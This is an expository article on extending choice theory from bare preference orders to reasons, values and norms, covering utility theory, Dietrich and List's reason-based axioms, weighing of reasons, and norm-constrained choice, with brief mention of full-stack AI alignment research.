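# Extending choice theory beyond preferences and utilities to reasons, values and norms

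## What a utility function says about a choice and what it leaves out

Choice theory is the formal study of how an agent selects among options. Economists use it to model consumers and voters, philosophers use it to ask when a set of choices is rational, and engineers use it to design machines that act. In its standard form, the theory describes an agent by a ranking of the options, or by numbers that represent the ranking, and takes the ranking as given. Some philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed models that derive the ranking from reasons, values and social rules.

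### A choice among three holidays

A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. A choice function specifies which option or options the agent chooses from each menu. Suppose Nia and Tom can each go to Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff, but on some days one of the three is sold out. (The destinations come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*.)

| Menu | Nia chooses | Tom chooses |
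|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff |
| Amsterdam, Bangkok | Bangkok | Bangkok |
| Amsterdam, Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff |
| Bangkok, Cardiff | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Nia's choices fit a single ranking, with Cardiff at the top and Amsterdam at the bottom. Tom's fit none. He takes Cardiff when all three are on sale and switches to Bangkok when Amsterdam, which he wasn't going to choose anyway, drops out. He violates contraction consistency, the condition that an option chosen from a large menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. For an agent who picks exactly one option from every menu that a finite stock of options allows, this condition settles the matter: if the choices meet it, some ranking yields them, and if they break it, no ranking does. (Agents who may accept several tied options have to meet a further condition.)

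Tom may have an excuse if Amsterdam sold out because travellers were fleeing a storm over north-west Europe, since he has then learned something about Cardiff too. Defenders of contraction consistency reply that they intend it only for changes of menu that give no new information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* reports this defence but adds that it is unclear how far anyone can identify the exempt cases without relying on conditions of the same kind.

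A ranking of this sort is a preference order if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if the agent can compare any two options, and transitive if x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone with a ticket to Amsterdam prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff. She should be willing to pay a little to swap her ticket for one to Bangkok, then Cardiff, then Amsterdam again, which leaves her with her original ticket and less money.

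A utility function assigns numbers to the options so that a preferred option always gets the higher number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so Nia's could be 0, 1, 2 or 0, 1, 500. This means their averages can't be used to compare gambles. Suppose one coin toss is between prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another is between prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the prizes the same, but the second toss now has the higher average, 5.

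Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to get utilities that can be averaged. Suppose Nia can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam. As the probability of Cardiff rises, she prefers Bangkok until it reaches three quarters, when she doesn't mind which she gets. On a scale that puts Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok then has a utility of 0.75. This is also the lottery's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its prizes weighted by their probabilities: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.

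This procedure assumes that Nia ranks lotteries by their expected utility. In their representation theorem, Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that her preferences over lotteries can be described this way if and only if they meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if she ranks Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff, some lottery over Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good to her as Bangkok. The fourth, independence, requires that if she likes one lottery at least as much as another, she still does when the same third prize is mixed into both with the same probability. If her preferences meet all four conditions, her utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the result to agents who are not given probabilities and rely on their own beliefs about what will happen.

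The theorem derives utilities from preferences. It doesn't show that Nia calculates anything, or that she prefers Cardiff because its utility is higher. The utilities don't determine how much she cares, either. Two travellers can have the same utility function, including the 0.75 for Bangkok, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other just dislikes it less than the alternatives.

### A summary of choices or a cause of them

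Nineteenth-century economists thought a utility function described pleasure, and that people chose what gave them more of it. According to the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed to define preference by choice, without any reference to the mind.

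Economists still dispute which of two readings of "preference" and "belief" suits their science. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) illustrates them with a man who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. An economist explains this by the man's preference for coffee and his belief that the café has some and the office has none. On the behaviourist reading, the two terms merely redescribe the pattern in what he does. On the mentalist reading, preferences and beliefs are mental states that cause him to go, and his choices are evidence for them, much as a track in a detector is evidence for an electron.

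Whether the conditions above hold depends partly on what "preference" means. If a preference is simply what a person would choose, completeness always holds, because anyone forced to choose will choose something. Completeness can fail if a preference is a judgment that one option is better, since a person may have no such judgment about, say, whether two more people learning to read is better than two more people living to sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. They can then ask what explains the judgments, a question that a strict behaviourist would place outside the theory.

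### One choice with three explanations

Suppose Nia turns down Bangkok for Cardiff and three friends explain why. Gwen says it's the rugby, which Nia loves. Huw says Nia thinks her grandparents' language, Welsh, is worth keeping alive, and in Cardiff she will spend a week speaking it. Mair says Nia's grandfather turns eighty that week, and everybody in her family comes home for such a birthday and thinks everybody should.

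Gwen appeals to a taste. Huw appeals to a value, a standard an agent uses to judge options good or bad. The value is distinct from the ranking that results. Mair appeals to a norm, a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and think they ought to follow. Whichever friend is right has identified Nia's motivating reason, a consideration that affects what she prefers or does. A normative reason is a consideration that bears on what she ought to prefer or do, whether or not it moves her. If her grandfather is gravely ill and she doesn't know, his illness is a normative reason to go to Cardiff but not yet a motivating one.

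All three stories are compatible with the same utilities: 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. But they imply different choices when circumstances change. If Gwen is right, a cancelled match may send Nia to Bangkok. If Mair is right, the match is irrelevant, but Nia would be free to go elsewhere if the family moved the party to another week. Nobody can tell from the three utilities which piece of news would change her mind. A modeller can split Cardiff into "Cardiff with the birthday" and "Cardiff without it" and give each its own utility, but this works only if the modeller already suspects that the birthday matters.

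The numbers also leave out deliberation, the reasoning by which an agent forms or revises preferences, beliefs or intentions. Perhaps Nia had settled on Bangkok until her sister asked how she would feel about the photographs afterwards. Expected utility theory can represent part of such a conversation, since new information changes probabilities. But if the conversation changed what Nia cares about, the theory assigns her one utility function before it and another after it, without explaining the change.

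*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on fitting AI systems and institutions to what people value, makes the same objection with more serious examples. A person who puts career before relationships has the same preference order whether ambition or pressure from the people around her drives the choice. When one community ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way, the model contains only the two opposed orderings, not the arguments each side could put to the other. The paper grants that a utility function could in principle carry such information, but only over "impractically large state spaces".

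Decision theorists left these things out on purpose. They wanted a minimal account of rationality that applies to any agent, regardless of what it cares about, and this minimalism is a large part of why the same mathematics has been used for kidney exchanges and school admissions. Doubts about the foundations nevertheless arose within the field, independently of AI. In his London School of Economics doctoral thesis, *Reasons, rationality and preferences*, Yasgur (2012) argued that the formal theories rest on a concept of preference that has no workable interpretation, and that this threatens the usual arguments for completeness and transitivity. He took reasons as the basic concept and built an account of preferences from them. He still defended both conditions, though with different force and only in specified domains, so starting from reasons need not mean abandoning the standard theory.

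### "Thick" and "thin"

Models of choice are called thick when they represent reasons, values or norms explicitly instead of starting from a bare ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces how the meaning of "thick" has shifted. In 1968, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle wrote of thick descriptions, which present what people do as purposeful activity, not just bodily movement. "Nia sat on a train for three hours" is thin in this sense, and "Nia went home for an eightieth birthday" is thicker. In 1973, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up the phrase for the significance that such details have in a particular culture. A description thick enough for Geertz would include what an eightieth birthday means in Nia's family and how people would interpret her absence.

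In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams wrote of thick concepts, such as cruel, tactful or selfish, which both evaluate and describe. Ryle's and Geertz's descriptions, by contrast, need not evaluate. To call an act selfish is normally to criticise it, but the word applies only if the agent put herself first. "Good", "right" and "ought" are thin because they evaluate and tell us little else. Williams's thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world", and many are local in Geertz's way. For example, "chaste" has a use only where people hold a certain sexual morality.

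Edelman and colleagues invoke both traditions, and they require a thick model to have both content and structure. They consider a preference order too thin because it lacks information about justification and social meaning, a complaint close to Ryle's and Geertz's. They also find a list of plain-English principles, such as a company might write for its AI system, too thin. The list contains plenty of meaning, but someone who writes "be helpful" has not committed to any view of what a value is or how one value bears on another. A thick model need not contain any of Williams's concepts; for example, a model with a slot for "the family expects it" is thick even if it never uses a word like "selfish".

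### The programme and its two routes

The call for thick models under that name comes from an unpublished, undated draft manifesto for a new academic field, whose main authors are Joe Edelman and Tan Zhi-Xuan. They hold that microeconomics, game theory, social choice, mechanism design (the design of rules such as auctions and voting systems) and welfare economics are all limited because they model agents as "thinly rational and context-free" and don't explain where their preferences come from. They give AI as the reason to act now. Developers need an objective to train a system on, and what people click is a poor guide to what benefits them. Language models also make it feasible to interview very large numbers of people about their values, whereas economists once had to rely on votes and purchases.

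The Meaning Alignment Institute helps to coordinate work on full-stack alignment, and its *Five Levels for Full Stack Alignment* lists areas of research. *Full-Stack Alignment*, published in December 2025, grew largely out of the Workshop on Thick Models of Choice, which the HAI Lab at Oxford held that March. Lowe, Edelman and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a machine-learning workshop, with "thicker" instead of "thick" in the subtitle. Edelman and Tan had written that alignment methods based on explicit values or norms were "showing clear advantages" over revealed preference. The December paper is a little less confident, conceding that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

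The draft presents two approaches as complementary. One keeps the utility function and adds information about norms and values to it. The other rebuilds the theory on new representations, with new accounts of what makes a choice good and what counts as the solution of a game.

Nia's holiday shows how they differ. Suppose Bangkok gets 5 points for enjoyment and Cardiff gets 3. A modeller on the utility route might add 4 points to any option that keeps the family rule, so Cardiff scores 7 and Nia goes there. A modeller who rebuilds might start from the rule, removing the options that break it if at least one option keeps it, then ranking the rest by enjoyment. Nia again goes to Cardiff. If Bangkok's enjoyment score rises to 8, Nia goes to Bangkok in the first model, because the bonus no longer covers the gap in enjoyment, but still goes to Cardiff in the second. If the bonus is larger than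 any possible gap in enjoyment, the models agree on every menu of certain outcomes, but they can still disagree about lotteries. With any finite bonus, Nia will accept some small risk of missing the birthday in return for a better week, whereas a model that starts from the rule can forbid her to take that risk.

Edelman and colleagues object that the bonus turns a social practice into a private reward. People who applaud at the end of a concert are expressing appreciation in the way their society does, and a few points of satisfaction from clapping explain that poorly. Designers who rebuild the theory instead lose the provable guarantees of the standard theories, for instance that no voter gains by lying under a given voting rule, and must find other grounds for trusting what they build. In *Rationale for a Field Building Effort*, an earlier version of the draft, Edelman and Tan expect thick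 theories to supply guarantees of their own, some for kinds of goodness that nobody has properly conceptualised yet, but they prove none.

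## How reasons produce preferences

At least one thick model, presented in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013), has theorems. It derives an agent's preferences from the reasons that move the agent at the time, together with a fixed ranking of combinations of reasons. When different reasons move the agent, the preferences can change while the ranking stays the same. In the model's terms, Gwen, Huw and Mair, who each explained Nia's preference for Cardiff, disagree about which reasons move her.

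### One preference order for each set of reasons

The theory starts with a set X of mutually exclusive options, which may be holidays, policies or whole possible worlds. A possible reason is a proposition that is true of some options and false of others. For example, "there is rugby to watch" is true of Cardiff and false of Bangkok. M is the set of propositions that motivate the agent at a given time. These reasons can conflict, and no option has to satisfy all of them.

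Dietrich and List attribute one preference order to the agent for each psychologically possible M. When M moves her, x ≽ᴹ y means that she likes x at least as much as y, x ≻ᴹ y that she prefers x, and x ∼ᴹ y that she is indifferent. She has only one of these orders at a time. The others describe how she would rank the options if different reasons moved her, and she needn't be aware of them.

They leave it to psychology to explain how a proposition gets into M, but sketch three possible answers. It may be enough that the agent draws the distinction. Nobody's choices depend on whether the number of grains of sand in the world is even, because nobody draws that distinction. The agent may instead have to grasp what the proposition involves. On this view, a policy maker who knows that one option leads to war, but has no idea what war is like, will remain unmoved. Or a proposition may move her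 only while she attends to it or uses it as a criterion.

Nothing yet connects a person's preferences in one state with her preferences in another. If she has ten possible reasons and every selection of them can occur, there are 1,024 possible sets M, and she could have any preference order for each. Two axioms connect these orders. M(x) denotes the set of reasons in M that are true of x.

> Axiom 1. If M(x) = M(y), then x ∼ᴹ y.

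If exactly the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the agent is indifferent between them.

> Axiom 2. If M′ contains every reason in M, and none of the additional reasons in M′ is true of x or y, then x ≽ᴹ y if and only if x ≽ᴹ′ y.

If new reasons start to motivate an agent but none of them is true of either option, her preference between the two stays the same. For example, if Nia starts to care about tropical heat, this doesn't change her preference between Cardiff and Amsterdam, neither of which has it.

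Axiom 1 is close to a definition if propositions move people as soon as they draw the distinction, or only while they attend to it. If people have to grasp what a proposition involves before it moves them, Axiom 1 is a fairly bold psychological hypothesis, because it implies that features people know about but can't picture make no difference to them.

> Theorem 1. The preference orders satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if there is a weighing relation ≥ over combinations of reasons such that, for every M and all x and y, x ≽ᴹ y if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y).

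So the agent ranks two options as if she listed the motivating reasons true of each and checked which list stood higher in the weighing relation. The same relation serves for every M. (The theorem assumes that if two sets of motivating reasons are possible, the set of reasons they share is possible too.)

### A health-care example

In one of Dietrich and List's examples, an agent compares four health-care systems, and two propositions can motivate her: A, that care is available to everyone, and C, that it is cheap for her. If A has a weight of 2 and C a weight of 1, each system's score is the sum of the weights of the motivating reasons that are true of it.

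| System | A and C move her | Only A | Only C | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For everyone, cheap for her | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| For everyone, not cheap for her | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Not for everyone, cheap for her | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not for everyone, not cheap for her | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column gives one of the four preference orders in the example. When both reasons move her, she ranks the systems strictly from top to bottom. When only A does, she ignores the cost to herself, and when only C does, she ignores everybody else. A single weighing relation yields all four orders: {A, C} > {A} > {C} > ∅, where ∅ is the empty combination. The numbers are only a convenience at this stage, since weights of 10 and 1 would have given the same rankings.

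The example also shows how the axioms make one weighing relation possible. The agent weighs {A} against ∅ in two cases. In the first, both reasons move her and she compares expensive care for everyone with the system that has neither advantage. In the second, only A moves her and she compares the two cheap systems. A single weighing relation can cover both cases only if her preferences agree, and the axioms ensure that they do. C is true of neither expensive system, so by Axiom 2 she ranks them the same way whether or not C moves her. When only A moves her, Axiom 1 makes her indifferent between the cheap and expensive versions of each system, so she must rank the cheap pair as she ranks the expensive pair. Dietrich and List prove the general theorem in the same way, by considering only the reasons that two states share, exchanging options that are equivalent given those reasons, and then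 restoring the remaining reasons.

The theory allows more than one view of what the weighing relation is. It may record the agent's judgments that some combinations of reasons are better than others, or just her dispositions to prefer options with some combinations over options with others.

### Three cars and a cycle

Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that the weighing relation is transitive, even though every preference order the relation generates is transitive. Suppose a car buyer's possible reasons are that the car is fast (F), big (B) or environmentally friendly (E). The buyer can choose a Hummer (F and B), a sports Beetle (F and E) or a family hybrid (B and E).

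| Reasons that move the buyer | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| F and B | Hummer, then Beetle, then hybrid |
| B and E | Hybrid, then Hummer, then Beetle |
| F and E | Beetle, then hybrid, then Hummer |
| One reason alone | The two cars with that feature tie, ahead of the third |
| All three, or none | All three cars tie |

Each row is a valid order, and together the rows satisfy both axioms. When F and B motivate her, she prefers the Beetle to the hybrid. Only F is true of the Beetle and only B of the hybrid, so {F} > {B}. When B and E motivate her, she prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, so {B} > {E}. When F and E motivate her, she prefers the hybrid to the Hummer, so {E} > {F}. The weighing relation is therefore cyclic, but her preferences are not, because she never has to compare {F}, {B} and {E} in the same state of mind.

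The example now adds four cars: a Ferrari that is only fast, an old diesel van that is only big, a small Prius that is only environmentally friendly, and a Trabant that is none of these. When the buyer cares about all three properties, {F}, {B} and {E} each correspond to a car, and her preference order must rank the first three cars without a cycle. If she stops caring about the environment, her preference between the Ferrari and the van stays the same by Axiom 2, since neither is environmentally friendly. The same argument applies to the other two comparisons, so the cycle can't return.

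Dietrich and List call the possible reasons weakly independent if, for every combination that some option satisfies, there is an option of which exactly those reasons are true and no others. Theorem 2 states that, for weakly independent reasons, the preference orders satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if a complete and transitive weighing relation generates them. (Here they assume that any two possible sets of motivating reasons fit inside some larger possible set.)

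This condition is harder to meet than it seems in the car example. It fails whenever one reason entails another. For example, no treatment prolongs life by at least two years without prolonging it by at least one. It also fails if a proposition and its negation are both possible reasons, because one or the other is true of every option, so no option has the empty combination of reasons. A modeller who wants a transitive weighing relation therefore has to choose the list of reasons carefully.

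### When reasons add up

In the health-care example each reason has its own weight. In general, weights of this kind give the rule that x ≽ᴹ y if and only if

Σ w(R) for all R in M(x) ≥ Σ w(R) for all R in M(y).

Reasons with positive weights count in favour of the options they are true of, and reasons with negative weights count against them. This is the idea behind pros and cons, and it is exactly right for some decisions. *"Adding Up" Reasons* (Nair 2021) gives the example of a restaurant and a cinema across a bridge with a $25 toll. Neither the meal nor the film alone is worth the toll, but together they are. Weights of 15 for the meal, 15 for the film and −25 for the toll capture this.

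Additive weights are separable, meaning that adding the same further reasons to two combinations doesn't change their ranking. A companion paper, *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2013), contains an axiom that amounts to this condition and strengthens Axiom 2. Under Axiom 2, new motivating reasons leave the preference between x and y unchanged if they are true of neither option. The stronger axiom extends this to reasons that are true of both. If every subset of a possible M is also possible, Axiom 1 and the stronger axiom hold exactly when a separable weighing relation generates the preferences. Dietrich and List don't defend the stronger axiom in general, because they want to allow for reasons that interact.

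Reasons may interact, so that their weights don't simply add. John Horty's example is a runner for whom heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home, but who finds heat less of a burden when it rains. In a sharper version, from Keeling's (2021) *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, one ought to run if it is both hot and wet or neither, and otherwise not. No additive weights fit this version. Let staying at home score 0 and running score r, with heat adding h to the score for running and rain adding n. Then r > 0, r + h < 0, r + n < 0 and r + h + n > 0. Adding the first and last conditions gives 2r + h + n > 0, but adding the middle two gives 2r + h + n < 0.

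Defenders of additive weights can answer that the example lists the wrong reasons. On their view, the reason against the run is discomfort, which heat and rain produce separately but not together, and discomfort can have a constant weight. Keeling accepts that this answer isn't obviously ad hoc. Defenders could also answer that the rain, besides being a reason itself, changes the weight of the heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* calls such factors modifiers and distinguishes them from reasons. A variant of Nair's bridge example can be treated similarly. If the film and the only sitting for dinner are at the same time, the two reasons together are no stronger than one. The sum is still 5 if "crossing the bridge" is a single option. If the options are instead "cross for the film" and "cross for dinner", each scores −10 and the agent stays at home, as she should.

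Keeling therefore rests his case on a different argument. Sometimes either of two factors is enough to settle what one ought to do, and sometimes it takes both. He argues that the additive model can accommodate only one of these patterns. But in his version of the model, an absent factor counts against an act as heavily as its presence would count in favour, whereas for Dietrich and List a reason that isn't true of an option adds nothing. Their additive weights can produce both patterns as long as something else sets the threshold. With a toll of 25, it takes both the film and the dinner to justify the trip, and with a toll of 10 either is enough. The runner is a better counterexample to their additive case than these patterns are.

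Holism about reasons is the view that a reason's force can depend on which other reasons are present, and atomism is the view that it cannot. Theorem 1 is compatible with both, since the weighing relation ranks whole combinations of reasons. But holism makes the model much larger. With additive weights, the modeller needs only ten numbers for ten reasons, but without additivity may have to rank as many as 1,024 combinations. The modeller also can't call heat a reason against running in general, because whether it counts for or against running depends on the other reasons present.

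### Uncertain outcomes and Sher's theory

To cover lotteries, Dietrich and List assume that, for any given M, the agent ranks them by expected utility. They keep Axiom 1 for options that are certain and extend Axiom 2 to lotteries in which every added reason has zero probability of being true of the outcome. If the possible reasons are weakly independent, the agent's preferences then come from a function W that gives each combination of reasons a number. For each M, this function induces the utility function

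uᴹ(x) = W(M(x)).

Ordinary expected utility theory is the special case in which M never changes and contains enough reasons to allow any assignment of utilities to the options.

Now the size of the weights matters, as it does whenever utilities are averaged. In the health-care example, weights of 10 and 1 no longer give the same preferences as weights of 2 and 1. The extension adds a link between the agent's utility functions in different states M. It doesn't help anyone who doubts the conditions behind expected utility, such as independence, since the agent has to meet them in every state.

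Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, starts from expected value and defines the weight of a reason by what the agent would gain from learning it. Getting a coffee and having won the lottery is better than getting a coffee and not having won, but a win is no reason to get a coffee. So he compares two acts, A and B, and defines the weight of a reason R for A over B as

w(R, A vs B) = EV(A vs B given R) − EV(A vs B),

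where EV(A vs B) is the expected difference in value between the two acts. A lottery win improves the coffee and the alternative equally, and has no weight.

One of Sher's cases shows how this handles overlapping reasons. A patient has two reasons to take a treatment: it would prolong her life by at least one year, and it would prolong it by at least two. Suppose, for illustration, that she initially assigns probabilities of ½ to no benefit, ¼ to exactly one extra year and ¼ to exactly two, and values the treatment by the years it adds. The expected gain is 0.75 years. If she learns that she will gain at least one year, it rises to 1.5, so this reason has a weight of 0.75. If she learns instead that she will gain at least two, it rises to 2, so that reason has a weight of 1.25. Together the two facts have a weight of 1.25, made up of 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for what the second adds once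 she knows the first. Adding their separate weights would give 2, which counts the first fact twice. Sher proved that weights do add if learning either reason leaves the weight of the other unchanged.

If the probabilities in Sher's account are the agent's own degrees of belief, anything she is already sure of can have hardly any weight, because learning it would change nothing. Sher instead uses "deliberative" probabilities, which seem to set aside what the agent knows. In *Sher on the weight of reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that these have no independent meaning. "Murder is wrong" is a very strong reason not to murder, so on Sher's account its deliberative probability must be close to zero. Schwarz argues that this amounts to choosing the probabilities to fit the desired weights, and that it leaves no way to check whether two reasons are independent.

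Nair is more hopeful, partly because Sher showed that one can also go in the other direction and construct probabilities and utilities from numerical weights that meet certain conditions. But Nair concedes that this assumes reasons have numerical weights. Schwarz finds one of the conditions implausible, namely that distinct reasons never weigh the same. Theorem 1 has the advantage on this point, since it requires only preference orders and yields only a comparison of combinations. Sher's theory explains more about why two reasons together weigh less than the sum of their separate weights.

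### Explaining a preference and justifying it

M contains what moves the agent, which may not be what ought to move her. To study what ought to move her, Dietrich and List replace M with N, the set of her normative reasons, and ≽ᴹ with ≽ᴺ, the preference order she ought to have given those reasons. The mathematics stays the same. If Nia doesn't know that her grandfather is gravely ill, his illness isn't in M. Whether it is in N depends on whether one thinks a fact can be a normative reason for someone who has no way of knowing it.

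An agent's motivating reasons and her weighing relation are enough to explain her preference. Justifying it also requires showing that those reasons are proper normative reasons and that she weighs them acceptably. For example, a policy maker may support the invasion of an oil-producing country because he expects it to bring cheap oil. That explains his preference, but it would count as a justification under hardly any theory of just war.

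The model separates reasons from their weighing, so someone can go wrong in either. Another policy maker might rightly consider both the oil and the war dead, but still rank cheap oil with a war above expensive oil without one. A preference can also be justifiable without being justified, if an acceptable set of reasons and an acceptable weighing would have led to it but the agent reached it another way. Politicians exploit this when they defend a decision with respectable reasons that played no part in it.

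The formalism doesn't determine which reasons belong in N or how an agent should weigh them. That requires a moral theory or a theory of prudence. But the formalism can help locate a disagreement. Two people who rank the health-care systems differently may be responding to different reasons, or they may both accept A and C but weigh them differently. An argument about which reasons are relevant will help only in the first case.

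### Wine, coffee cups and umbrellas

Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A man would rather eat at McDonald's than at an organic vegan restaurant for teetotallers. Then he begins to care whether there is Bordeaux with dinner. This makes his attitude to food in general more refined, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither restaurant serves wine, so the new reason is true of neither, and under Axiom 2 his preference should not have changed. Dietrich and List reply that the example leaves out a reason, because he has also begun to care whether the food is sophisticated, which is true of one of the restaurants.

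This is a quite believable description of the man. But a modeller can give the same reply whenever someone's preferences seem to violate the axiom, by positing another reason that entered M unnoticed. A rival diagnosis is that the man may have always cared about price, speed and sophistication, and the thought of Bordeaux changed how he weighs them. In that case, no single weighing relation generates his preferences both before and after. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change a weighing relation, and his change of taste alone isn't enough to decide between the two diagnoses.

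In the companion paper, Dietrich and List answer the charge that their theory can accommodate anything. A full test needs hypotheses about which sets M are possible, which M each observable situation brings about, and what the weighing relation is. Any one of these alone can have testable consequences. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, she can't sort her options into more than eight levels of preference, since three yes-or-no properties allow only eight combinations. If she reliably distinguishes nine, the hypothesis or the theory is false. Axiom 2 can fail a test only if the tester specifies what M contains before looking at the preferences.

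Another doubt is whether the members of M are reasons at all. Schwarz (2023), in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who is offered coffee in a red cup and peppermint tea in a blue one, and prefers the coffee for its taste. A modeller who puts only "the cup is red" into M predicts the right preference, but the colour of the cup isn't a reason for it. One could stipulate that M contains only the agent's reasons, but then the theory assumes the notion of a reason and can't explain it. A larger set of options would expose the mistake about the cups. If both drinks came in red cups, a person moved only by redness would be indifferent between them, and this coffee drinker isn't. But adding options doesn't help to separate features that always occur together.

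Schwarz's umbrella example is harder to deal with. You carry an umbrella because it is raining, which is a good reason. But it rains whether you carry the umbrella or not, so the rain doesn't distinguish the outcomes you are choosing between. They differ in whether you are warm and dry and whether you have both hands free. You ultimately care about things like warmth, not about the rain. Schwarz concludes that reasons have two roles. Some, like warmth, are features that make outcomes better or worse, and others, like the rain, indicate that an act will bring such features about. Dietrich and List model reasons like warmth, and Sher models reasons like the rain.

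This restricts the theory more than its examples suggest. Dietrich and List illustrate a motivating reason with a woman who goes to a café because coffee is available there. The availability of coffee matters because it enables her to drink some, so it resembles the rain. If options are roughly described acts, such as going to the café, reasons like this can belong to M. If they are complete outcomes, most of the reasons people give for their acts have to be modelled as part of the agent's beliefs.

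### How much of this is new

The idea that people want things for their properties is older than this theory. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster modelled consumers whose preferences over goods depend on the goods' characteristics. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* sets out multi-attribute utility theory, which decision analysts use. To compare cars, for example, an analyst lists the attributes that matter, such as price, safety and fuel consumption, describes each car by its values on them, and assigns utilities to these combinations of values. Dietrich and List cite Keeney and Raiffa among works that are relevant to reasons but don't mention them. Schwarz, who likes multi-attribute utility theory, calls their proposal "a rebranded version" of it with some added flexibility.

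For a single set M of motivating reasons, the theory does amount to a multi-attribute model. The reasons are yes-or-no attributes, and the weighing relation ranks combinations of them. But M can change, whereas Keeney and Raiffa's analyst settles the attributes at the outset. The theorems give the conditions under which one ranking of combinations serves for every M. How useful this is depends on how people actually change. If someone reweighed her reasons each time a new one began to motivate her, the theory would offer no more than a separate multi-attribute model for each M.

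## Choices that change with the menu or the description

A guest at a birthday party wants as much cake as he can get, but his mother taught him never to take the largest slice. He takes the medium slice when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large one. If someone has already taken the large slice, the medium slice is the largest left, so he takes the small one.

| Slices on the plate | He takes |
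|---|---|
| Small, medium, large | Medium |
| Small, medium | Small |
| Medium, large | Medium |
| Small, large | Small |

The guest violates contraction consistency because he takes the medium slice when all three are available but not when the large one is gone. His choices follow the same pattern as Tom's choices of holiday, with the large slice corresponding to Amsterdam, the medium to Cardiff and the small to Bangkok, so no ranking of the slices can explain them. Unlike Tom's choices, which looked erratic, the guest's make sense to anyone who knows his rule.

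In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". In one of his examples, a dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would have taken one if there had been two.

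Sen's example of an invitation to tea works differently. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's offer of tea, but if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. She prefers tea in a drug-free house to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine. These preferences never change. The longer menu just tells her which kind of house it is. Tom's storm was a case of this sort, and defenders of contraction consistency exempt such cases. The apples are harder for them, because a second apple gives the guest no news about the first. It only makes the first one polite to take. (They can still count "an apple" and "the last apple" as different outcomes.)

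### Ranking only what the norm permits

One way to model the polite guest is to let the norm remove some options and then rank the rest. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, studied one such rule. The agent takes the second-largest option if a single option is larger than all the others, and otherwise takes one of the largest. If the slices weigh 100, 90 and 80 grams, he takes the 90-gram slice, but if they weigh 100, 100 and 80 grams, he takes one of the 100-gram slices. Baigent and Gaertner found conditions on a choice function that hold exactly when the agent follows this rule, so an observer could test for it from choices alone. The observer still has to have the rule in mind to know which conditions to test, so the result doesn't refute Sen.

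*Norm-Constrained Choices* (Xu 2007) gives such conditions for a stricter guest, who won't take a slice even when it is the only one. Two of them show how orderly his behaviour is. The first is a limited form of contraction consistency that applies as long as a particular option, here the largest slice, stays on the menu. While that slice is on the plate, removing others that he wasn't going to take doesn't change his choice.

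Xu's second condition reverses the standard requirement that an agent who chooses x over y and x over z must also choose x when all three are available. Under Xu's condition, the agent must not choose x from the three. The guest takes the small slice when it is paired with either the medium or the large one, but when all three are available, he can take the medium slice and still be modest.

Xu's framework also covers choices made in protest. Sen described a reader who chooses the government newspaper when several papers are on sale, but refuses the same paper when the government has banned the others, because she objects to the ban.

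Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, allow almost any norm. They write it as a set N of pairs (S, w), each of which means that the agent may not choose w from the menu S. For the guest in the table, N contains four pairs:

- ({small, medium, large}, large)
- ({medium, large}, large)
- ({small, large}, large)
- ({small, medium}, medium)

The only restriction is that the norm must leave at least one option on every menu. Let A(S) be the set of options that the norm permits on S. The choice function C is rational, conditional on the norm, if there is a relation R ("at least as good as") such that, for every menu S,

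C(S) = {x in A(S) : x R y for every y in A(S)}.

The agent therefore has to choose the best permitted option, even if a forbidden one is better. The guest's choices meet this condition because only the full plate leaves him with two permitted slices, and any R that ranks medium above small gives the right choice there.

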